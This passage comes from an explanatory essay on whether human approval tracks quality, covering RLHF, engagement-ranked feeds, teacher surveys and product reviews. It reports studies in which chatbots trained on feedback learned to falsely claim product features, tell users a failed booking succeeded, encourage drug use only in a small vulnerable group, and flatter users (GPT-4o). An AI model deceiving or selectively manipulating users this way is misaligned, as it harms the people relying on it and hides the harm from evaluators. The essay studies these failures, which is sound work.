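When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so training itself was probably not the cause. Rushing during the original ratings can't be the whole cause either, because the people who judged the arguments for the second reward model had no time limit. The evaluators who checked the final answers did have a time limit, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time would have kept them from being misled.

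This failure differs from a patient's gratitude for an antibiotic. The correct answer was in the passage, where a more careful reader could have found it. But someone who asks for advice about a purchase often can't check the answer until after buying.

### Asking again after the purchase

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three options. The chatbot can see the full list of features but the customer can't. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 scores 0.8.

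The argument for delayed feedback concerns whose expectations determine the rating. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating are

$$R_{\text{now}}=\mathrm{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{later}}=\mathrm{E}_{s\sim w}[U(s)]$$

where *s* is the true state of affairs, such as whether the television has 8K, and *U* is how well the customer does as a result. In the first formula, the average is over what the customer believes after the conversation (*b*). In the second, it is over the outcomes that a separate simulator considers likely (*w*). The chatbot's words can change *b*, but they can't change *w* as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation.

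Suppose the list doesn't give a television's resolution, half of such televisions have 8K, and a suitable one would score 0.8. The chatbot can admit that it doesn't know the resolution, or falsely claim to be sure.

| | "The resolution isn't specified" | "Yes, it has 8K" |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's belief that it has 8K | 50% | 95% |
| Customer's decision | Buys nothing | Buys it |
| Result the customer expects | 0 | +0.71 |
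| True average result | 0 | −0.10 |

Immediate ratings reward the false claim, while ratings based on the outcome reward the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues simulated the whole process, because waiting for real customers to regret their purchases would be slow and would mean deliberately exposing people to bad advice.

1. A large language model plays a customer, talks to two versions of the chatbot and decides what to buy from each.
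2. For ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer now picks the better service. For the new method, it first learns whether each purchase met its needs.
3. The researchers train the chatbot on about 10,000 of these choices.

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their results got steadily worse. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With delayed feedback, satisfaction and results both improved.

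Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
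| Average result for the customer | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. This is a worse outcome than Wen and colleagues found, where approval rose and accuracy stayed about the same. The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so honesty lowered the second chatbot's approval very little, even in the short term. Doctors who explain a refusal well also seem to lose little approval.

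This discourages lying even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the forecast and so gains nothing by lying. But a poor simulator can still teach bad advice. If it wrongly predicted that cheap televisions always break, the chatbot would learn to recommend expensive ones without lying. A shop is also an unusually easy setting, because the simulator only has to look up whether the product has the feature, and no such list exists for advice about a marriage. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with several stages over a long time would need more elaborate simulations.

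### Who finds out

Because hospitals keep patient records and governments register deaths, Fenton and colleagues could look for harm that patients had no way of reporting. Companies that run chatbots usually have no comparable records. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that these companies rarely observe whether a conversation later changed the user's behaviour or helped with the original problem. They see a thumbs-up immediately but may never learn that a user's attempt at reconciliation failed.

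Even if it did, it would be hard to use in training. A friendship may recover or break down months after a conversation about it, for many reasons unrelated to the advice. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, because longer delays leave fewer and noisier results and make it harder to work out which answer caused them. Training then tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. The problem is much smaller when a user asks for code, runs it and sees it crash a minute later.

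The evidence on AI is in one respect better than the evidence on medicine. Satisfied and dissatisfied patients are different people, so critics could explain Fenton and colleagues' result by differences in illness or temperament. RLHF ratings are comparisons, so a rater's cheerfulness doesn't favour either answer. Researchers also can't make two copies of a hospital, but they can train two copies of a model on different feedback, as Liang and colleagues did.

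But a sycophantic chatbot may make it harder for users to find out that they are wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and stated how confident they were. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot showed them another example. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even.

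Many people's first guess in such a task is a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. A chatbot that tries to agree will then offer 8-10-12, which fits both rules. If the numbers can go up to 20, the narrow rule allows 8 possible sets and the true rule allows 1,000. A user who thinks the chatbot picked its example at random should conclude that 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one. Someone who had given the narrow rule only a 10% chance would now give it 93%, even though they reasoned correctly from their belief about the chatbot.

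Of the participants who saw random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose. Batista and Griffiths found that the ordinary chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Participants could get examples only from the chatbot, which made the task harder than most real situations. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel can still talk to the other person involved, though Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a flattering chatbot makes people less inclined to do so.

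## Judging by behaviour: engagement-optimized media

Students and patients who fill in a rating form know they are judging someone, but people scrolling through a social media feed mostly judge what they see without meaning to. The platform records what they click, how long they watch and what they reply to, and treats this engagement as a sign of what they value. A learned model scores each available post by predicting how the user would react to it, and the feed shows the posts with the highest scores.

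Quality is harder to define for a media feed than for a calculus course. Researchers mostly judge it by what people say they want to see when asked, but a feed can also harm people who never look at it, for instance by spreading false health advice.

### How a feed ranks posts

The score is usually a weighted sum. For user *u* and post *i*,

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(u,i)$$

where $P_k$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k*, such as liking the post or replying to it, and $w_k$ is the number of points the platform gives that action. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

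Suppose a feed has room for one of two posts, a friend's holiday photo or a quarrelsome post about politics. The chances below are invented, but the last two rows use real weights.

| | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user likes it | 20% | 4% |
| Chance that the user comments | 0.5% | 3% |
| Score with 1 point for either action | 0.205 | 0.07 |
| Score with 1 point for a like and 30 for a comment (Facebook, 2018) | 0.35 | 0.94 |
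| Score with 0.5 points for a like and 5 for a comment (X, 2026) | 0.125 | 0.17 |

With equal weights the photo easily scores highest, but with either company's weights the political post does, even though the user's expected behaviour is the same in every row. The formula also gives a comment that congratulates a friend the same points as one that insults a stranger.

Facebook's figures come from an internal point system for measuring how much interaction posts produced. X, formerly Twitter, has published its weights, which Social Media Today listed in August 2026. The largest penalty is −234 points, for reporting a post to the platform. In the example, even a one-in-5,000 chance that the user would report the political post puts it back behind the photo. But the penalty mainly affects that user's own feed, so the post can still spread among people who would argue with it but not report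 it.

### YouTube moves from clicks to surveys

YouTube used to choose its suggestions by the number of clicks each video got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a television show because many people had landed on it while changing channels. A misleading title or picture could attract clicks even if viewers left within seconds.

YouTube therefore switched to watch time. It began to favour videos that lengthened the viewer's whole session, including whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%, as YouTube later reported, while total viewing time rose. At the time, the company told video makers that more watching was a sign that viewers were happier.

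It is harder to trick people into watching a video than into clicking on it, because they see some of it before deciding whether to stay. But people also watch things they don't value. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube blamed the watch-time metric for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. By 2021 YouTube was making a milder version of this criticism, giving the example of someone who stays up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

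YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewing never gets a rating, so the company trained a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would respond. This model has nearly the same function as a reward model in RLHF.

YouTube holds back some survey answers to check the model's predictions. This tests how well the model predicts the answers, but not whether the answers are a good guide to quality. As YouTube points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube has human evaluators assess videos against written guidelines and trains another model to imitate their verdicts. It demotes videos that this model classes as borderline, whatever viewers think of them.

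The search for a better measure continues. Beaupré, a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land, said that no metric on its own is a good indicator of value and gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never arrives.

### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and rank those posts higher in its News Feed (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). It presented the change as a sacrifice. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected time spent on Facebook to fall, and cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with one another.

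Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to trace what happened next. They found that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. By those measures, the change worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

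One reason is that publishers and politicians had noticed which posts now did well. The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. In terms of *A* = *Q* + *B*, publishers and politicians had found new ways to raise *B*.

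Facebook's researchers also found that reshared posts contained an inordinate amount of misinformation and violent content. The company had been favouring posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In spring 2020 it stopped doing this for civic and health posts, and early tests suggested that this reduced the spread of false material. According to a staff memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch a broader version of the change if it materially reduced the interaction score, which Facebook had introduced as a proxy for users' well-being.

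The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, but weaker evidence of how much effect the change had. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, so it had its own reasons to complain. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

Some press coverage also made the formula sound more sinister than it was. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that from 2017 Facebook had counted an emoji reaction as worth five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five new emojis, including "love" and "haha", got this weight, so Facebook had not singled out anger. The uniform weight still caused trouble. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, internal research in 2018 found that posts with many angry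 reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, and Facebook eventually cut the angry emoji's weight to zero.

### Why people scroll past the point they would choose

Even a platform run only to make its users happy could misread them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope someone takes the bowl away. A host who judges by behaviour alone will refill the bowl in both cases.

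Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the considered self gets a chance to leave. The considered self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and can foresee what the impulsive self will do. The model uses four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self, as long as it is still interested.
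- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The considered self stays interested for 1/(1−*q*) items on average. Impulse then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1−*p*) items, which bring no value and still cost *W* each. The average length of a visit and its average value to the considered self are therefore

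$$\text{engagement}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \text{value}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

and if the value would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose that *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
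| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

The platform can measure the middle column but not the last one. Engagement rises steadily until the user quits without warning, and it is highest when a visit is worth nothing.

Better content also lengthens visits. If *p* stays at zero while *v* rises to 1.52 and *q* to 0.92, the user views 12.5 items and the value of the visit rises from 5 to 6.5. If *p* rises to about 0.71 instead, the user also views 12.5 items, but the value of the visit falls to 2.5. The platform can't tell from session lengths which of these has happened.

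In practice, tempting content may also be more enjoyable, so *v* may rise with *p*. If *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to *p*, the value of a visit increases to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, then falls to zero as engagement keeps growing to more than 18 items. A platform could therefore run several successful experiments in which engagement and value rise together, and keep relying on engagement after value has started to fall.

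Checking whether users come back is only a partial safeguard, because users in this model return as long as a visit is worth anything. The model doesn't measure how moreish any real platform is. It also treats the considered self's wishes as the user's real ones, though someone who enjoys an idle evening of videos might disagree.

### Comparing Twitter's ranking with what users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they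 wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents.

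Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Across all tweets, the ranked feed matched what users said they wanted only slightly better than a chronological one, so engagement was a poor guide to their preferences. For political tweets it was harmful by this measure, since users would have preferred tweets sorted only by time. A plausible reason is the weight Twitter gave to replies. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the formula that Twitter published in March 2023 counted a reply as much as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet, and people often reply to things that annoy them.

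Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed much of this hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. A platform might do better still, because it has far more than 20 tweets to choose from.

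Measuring approval by asking people therefore erred towards their own side, much as readers favour newspapers that match their beliefs, while measuring it by their behaviour erred towards provocation. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study of 715 X users that points the same way. The study compared each user's feed with their answers to a standard questionnaire on personal values, and found that X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values.

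Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they rated 20 tweets one after another, which is not how people normally read a feed. Wanting to see a tweet also differs from benefiting from it, since some people would rather not see accurate news that they need.

### Evidence that feeds matter less

People who feel worse about political opponents just after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long. In 2023, Guess and colleagues published experiments comparing the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Milli and colleagues report that these experiments measured hostility between political camps from two weeks to three months after the start and found no significant effect of the ranking. A companion experiment found that reshares spread political news without detectably changing people's beliefs.

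These results are strong evidence against the idea that a ranked feed steadily embitters its readers, but they don't settle whether ranking does harm by changing what people post. If a Polish party writes angrier posts because Facebook rewards anger, users with a chronological feed see those posts too, and comparing the two groups of users will miss the effect. The experiments and the complaints in Facebook's internal documents could both be right.

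Some evidence from YouTube goes against the assumption that trash keeps people watching. When the company demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. According to YouTube, far more videos claim that the Earth is flat than that it is round, but they get far fewer views on average. The company has an interest in saying so, but independent studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for that content.

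### The thumbs-up in ChatGPT's training

An engagement-optimized feed is the closest of the human cases to AI training. A lecturer or a doctor has to notice what pleases people and decide to act on it. In a feed, a learned model predicts people's reactions and software promotes whatever scores well, for millions of people at once. The feedback comes from the people the content affects, as it does for a chatbot that learns from its users' clicks.

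OpenAI describes a similar formula for training its models. It combines several reward signals, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Suppose that the older signals score a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and that a new signal based on users' clicks scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If clicks have 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. If they have 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. These invented numbers show how adding a signal can lead training to reward flattery without anyone intending it.

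OpenAI suspects that something similar happened when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's training in April 2025. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed its system prompt on Sunday night to try to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

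OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its tests had a more basic weakness, which was that the small user trial that had reassured the company relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage patterns. A model trained to win clicks will tend to do well in a trial that counts them. OpenAI's launch checks included no separate test for sycophancy, so the expert testers' doubts were the main warning. A university would make the same mistake if it chose lecturers by their student ratings and then used the next term's ratings to confirm its choice.

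### Finding the users it works on

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of user feedback on its own, in a controlled setting with simulated users.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. It held four kinds of short conversation with users played by another language model, which then rated how satisfied each user would be. The researchers trained the model to give more answers like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated model.

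- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, asked a therapy chatbot for support. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they couldn't see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
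- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. But every simulated user in these runs rewarded it, and most real people presumably wouldn't approve of a therapist recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded such advice. The model learned to encourage drug use in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

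The model could tell them apart because each conversation included background on the user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also emerged when the background did not mention gullibility. Shapira and colleagues found that selecting answers by reward can raise sycophancy on some prompts and lower it on others. If prompts reveal what kind of person is asking, the same process can make sycophancy vary by person as well as by question, without the model needing a plan.

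This makes the problem hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the model could mislead all of them and 98% of its conversations would still look fine. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored no differently from the original. Those tests use their own prompts, which may not contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

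Williams and colleagues also tried using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about the booking, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

The experiment doesn't measure how many real users resemble the vulnerable 2%. The researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful answers would be rewarded, and they concede that the scenario about trying something harmful is unrealistic. They had good ethical reasons not to run the experiment on real people. They did show that a model given fairly simple training can identify a small group of exploitable users, if such users exist and their conversations reveal that they are exploitable. Larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, also became more harmful after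 the same kind of training.

Paid raters are harder for a model to manipulate than users are, because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal information about themselves in what they write, and so do raters who hold the conversations themselves. This is another reason to expect more sycophancy when the rater and the user are the same person.

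### Choosing posts and writing answers

A feed can only show posts that already exist, so the post that would best hold a particular user's attention may be missing, and publishers need time to learn what ranks well. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a vast amount of content to a host who can engineer chips to maximize a guest's consumption. The comparison better fits a chatbot, which writes a new answer for each user, using whatever that user has just revealed.

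A feed can respond to every click, whereas a chatbot mostly changes when its developer trains a new version, so the developer can test it first and keep the old one in reserve. Personalization narrows this difference. OpenAI saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

Experience with feeds is also a poor guide to what a chatbot's users will reward. Someone furious about a post may reply, which the platform counts as engagement, but a user furious with a chatbot's answer is more likely to click thumbs-down. Training on thumbs ratings should therefore push a chatbot towards agreement rather than the provocation that Milli and colleagues found on Twitter.

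That could change if developers trained chatbots to keep people talking. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and customer retention targets already reward longer interaction, even when less would be better for the user. They describe a reported case in which a speculative late-night chat turned into days of continuous conversation. The chatbot kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency while their sleep and eating deteriorated. A company that looked only at usage figures would have counted this user as unusually engaged.

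## When approval does track quality

Yes-men, lenient garages and angry feeds are a biased sample. Researchers tend to study a rating system after it has caused trouble, and few would study a restaurant that is popular because its food is good. Suppose approval misleads badly in 5 of every 100 institutions, and researchers write about all 5 but only 5 of the rest. Half of the published cases would then be failures, and a reader could easily think the problem is ten times as common as it is.

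This objection doesn't undermine the mechanisms. A single well-documented failure is enough to show that approval can go wrong in a particular way, but hand-picked failures, however many, don't show how often it does. People who compare AI training with these institutions sometimes want to draw the stronger conclusion that a model trained on approval is bound to become a flatterer.

### Does sycophancy have to follow?

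The argument usually runs like this:

1. Evaluators sometimes prefer agreement to truth.
2. Training makes whatever evaluators prefer more common.
3. Therefore training makes models more sycophantic.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because evaluators who sometimes prefer agreement may prefer the truth more often or more strongly. The argument also needs the premise that, when users are mistaken, evaluators prefer agreement to correction often enough and strongly enough to raise the overall rate of agreement.

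That claim is empirical and could be false. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, agreement had the higher average score on only 30 to 40% of prompts. The overall effect depends on the average change across all prompts, so the size of the score differences and how often the model agreed beforehand also matter.

The table uses their idealized version of RLHF with an optimization pressure *β* of 1. Agreement scores higher on 35% of the prompts, and correction scores one point higher on the other 65%.

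| Agreement before training | Agreement's lead on the 35% | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 point | 35% |
| 40% | 3 points | 45% |
| 10% | 1 point | 11% |

In the first row, training on approval makes the model less sycophantic. In the second, a larger lead on a minority of prompts outweighs a smaller lead on the majority. The third row has the same scores as the first, but sycophancy rises slightly because the model already corrects 90% of mistakes. It has little room to improve on prompts where correction scores higher, and a lot of room to get worse on prompts where correction scores lower.

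There is good evidence that training on human approval can make a model more sycophantic, though it doesn't have to. Whether it usually does is harder to judge. Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after full reinforcement learning and found that the trained version was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts. They also cite several earlier studies that found an increase. But Sharma and colleagues' experiments with Claude 2 gave mixed results, and nobody has drawn a random sample of reward models and prompts to estimate how common the increase is.

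### Asking schoolchildren about their teachers

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project is probably the best-known case of evaluators judging quality accurately. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began it in 2009 with nearly 3,000 volunteer teachers in six American school districts. Pupils rated their agreement with statements such as "My teacher explains difficult things clearly". They sealed their paper forms in opaque envelopes so they could criticise their teacher without worrying about being identified.

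The Gates Foundation's *Learning about Teaching* (2010) reports the first results, for mathematics and English teachers of children aged roughly nine to fourteen. The researchers measured learning by how far pupils' test scores exceeded what their earlier scores, backgrounds and classmates would predict. An unusually well-behaved class might praise its teacher and also learn a lot, so the researchers compared one class's answers about their teacher with the gains in another of that teacher's classes.

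| | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of all answers with gains in the other class | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Correlation for questions on order and hard work | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Correlation for all other questions | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Correlation for questions on whether the teacher cares | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Gap in gains between teachers with the best and worst quarter of answers | 0.13 standard deviations | 0.06 standard deviations |

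The gap in mathematics equals almost five months of schooling by the foundation's rough conversion. It is a little over a third of the 0.36 standard deviation gap that the researchers estimate a perfect measure would find.

Pupils' answers about caring predicted test gains less well than their answers about order and hard work, though the difference was small in mathematics. This fits the advice to ask about specific practices rather than popularity. Statements about how much time the class spent preparing for the state test were among the weaker predictors of gains in middle-school mathematics, which counts against the suspicion that these surveys reward drilling.

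Camburn (2012), in *Review of Asking Students about Teaching*, objected to a later MET publication that summed up the findings as "Students know an effective classroom when they experience one". He pointed out that, even after correction for measurement error, students' answers accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in teachers' results. They also added almost nothing to a teacher's record of past test gains. Using both together widened the mathematics gap only from 0.205 to 0.208 standard deviations. The surveys are more useful in subjects that have no standard test.

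The project did not assign pupils to teachers at random until after that first year. It then did so with more than 1,100 teachers, to test a measure that combined past test gains, classroom observations and pupils' survey answers. When this measure predicted that one teacher's pupils would gain one unit more than another's, they gained 0.96 units more on state tests, according to J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. On harder supplementary tests they gained 0.66 units more. These results support the combined measure, but they don't validate the surveys by themselves, since past test gains may account for most of its accuracy. *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues, 2017) tried to test each component separately, but its 66 teachers were too few to show whether a teacher's survey results would hold up with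 a randomly assigned class.

The MET results conflict less than they seem to with those from the US Air Force Academy, where highly rated professors raised results in the current course but lowered them in later ones. The MET researchers looked at end-of-year tests, so they could have missed the same pattern. They found that teachers who raised state test scores also tended to raise scores on a more conceptual mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.54 after correction for measurement error. That makes it less likely that teachers were only coaching pupils for the state test, but a test of what pupils still knew two years later would have been better evidence.

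The more serious gap is that teachers had little reason to optimize for their pupils' answers. The survey had been used for research and staff development for 11 years, and according to a 2012 brief from the MET project, school systems had only recently begun to consider it for formal evaluation. Once pay depends on whether a class agrees that "My teacher pushes everybody to work hard", some teachers will presumably find ways to win that agreement without getting pupils to work harder.

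### Satisfied customers and share prices

Companies have been under that kind of pressure for much longer, because customers who dislike a product can stop buying it. Fornell, Morgeson and Hult, in *Stock Returns on Customer Satisfaction Do Beat the Market* (2016), studied a fund that bought shares in companies with high or improving scores on the American Customer Satisfaction Index. The index draws on interviews with about 70,000 households a year and covers around 300 large companies. From 2000 to 2014 the fund gained 518%, while the S&P 500 rose 31%. The fund beat the S&P 500 in 14 of the 15 years.

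Fornell and colleagues explain the link mainly by repeat business. If a company keeps a share *r* of its customers each year, the value of those customers is

$$\text{value}=m\,\frac{r}{1+i-r}$$

where *m* is the yearly profit from them and *i* is the interest rate used to discount future profits. At an interest rate of 5%, a company that keeps 75% of its customers has a customer base worth 2.5 times its yearly profit. If it keeps 80%, the figure is 3.2, which is 28% more. A seller who tricks people into one purchase gives up most of this value.

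Fornell owns both the fund and the satisfaction index, a conflict of interest that the article discloses. An independent accounting firm audited the returns, but the fund's trading rules are not a fixed formula that an outsider could rerun. Other researchers have doubted that the pattern is real. Jacobson and Mizik left out computer, internet and utility companies and concluded that the remaining advantage was not statistically significant. *The Economic and Statistical Significance of Stock Returns on Customer Satisfaction* replied that Jacobson and Mizik's own estimate was still 5.4% a year above the market, and attributed the lack of significance to too little data.

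Whoever is right, share returns are an odd test of whether approval tracks quality, because they depend on whether investors had underestimated the value of satisfied customers. If investors had judged it correctly, the fund would have earned nothing extra even if satisfaction were an excellent guide to profit.

Profit isn't proof of quality either, since even a casino can have loyal customers. When Netflix raised its prices by 30 to 50% in 2011, its satisfaction score and share price both plunged, though customers were presumably reacting to the higher prices and not to worse films. The research supports the claim that satisfaction predicts whether customers come back. It doesn't establish whether they are right to come back, which is what matters for a flattering chatbot.

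### Reviews checked against tests

Studies of online reviews offer more direct evidence because they compare approval with an outside measure of quality. *Navigating by the stars*, by Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein, compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with test scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Of two products, the one with the higher user rating did better in the magazine's tests only 57% of the time, CU Boulder (2016) reported, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many average ratings were based on too few ratings to be informative. The averages also failed to predict resale prices and were higher for more expensive products.

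Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, found a similarly poor match. *Imperfect Progress*, a commentary on the original study, argued that reviews often greatly improve people's ability to judge quality, and that few shoppers consult *Consumer Reports*.

Most people would take 57% as a failure for online reviews and the MET figures as a success for pupils. Yet they are about the same size. If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that they rank a random pair in the same order is

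$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

With the pupils' correlation of 0.22 in mathematics, this comes to 57%. The MET researchers asked whether pupils' answers contained any information about teaching, while de Langhe and colleagues asked whether reviews deserve the trust shoppers place in them. A correlation of 0.22 reasonably supports answering yes to the first question and no to the second.

The type of product also matters. CU Boulder's examples include car seats, bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. The owner of a smoke alarm can say whether it was easy to install, but will probably never learn whether it would have gone off in time. Reviews of headphones or kitchen knives might track quality better.

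Heart surgery should be a hard case for the same reason, since the patient is unconscious during the operation. The evidence conflicts. In *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, Lu and Rui compared surgeons' RateMDs ratings with the results of bypass operations in Florida in 2013. They focused on patients who had come through the emergency department, to limit the effect of different kinds of patients ending up with different surgeons. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Can we trust online physicians’ ratings?* (2014), reported that five-star surgeons performed significantly better and that sicker patients were more likely to choose them.

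*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* looked at heart surgeons in five states and found no correlation between ratings and death rates, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. If sicker patients seek out the better-rated surgeons and the adjustment is incomplete, the results could hide a real difference in skill. The ratings were also based on very few reviews, with a median of four per surgeon and only one or two for about a third of the surgeons.

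Suppose that a tenth of the variation between individual reviews reflects the surgeon and the rest is luck or the patient's mood. The surgeon would then account for 31% of the variation between averages of four reviews, and 92% between averages of a hundred. More reviews wouldn't remove the effect of tastes that patients share, however. If nearly everyone rewards a warm bedside manner, averaging a hundred reviews will only measure bedside manner more precisely.

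### What the better cases have in common

Four conditions seem likely to make approval a better guide to quality: the evaluator sees the result, answers questions about particular events, judges more than once, and can go elsewhere. None of the four cases clearly meets all of these conditions.

| | Sees the result | Asked about events | Judges repeatedly | Can go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
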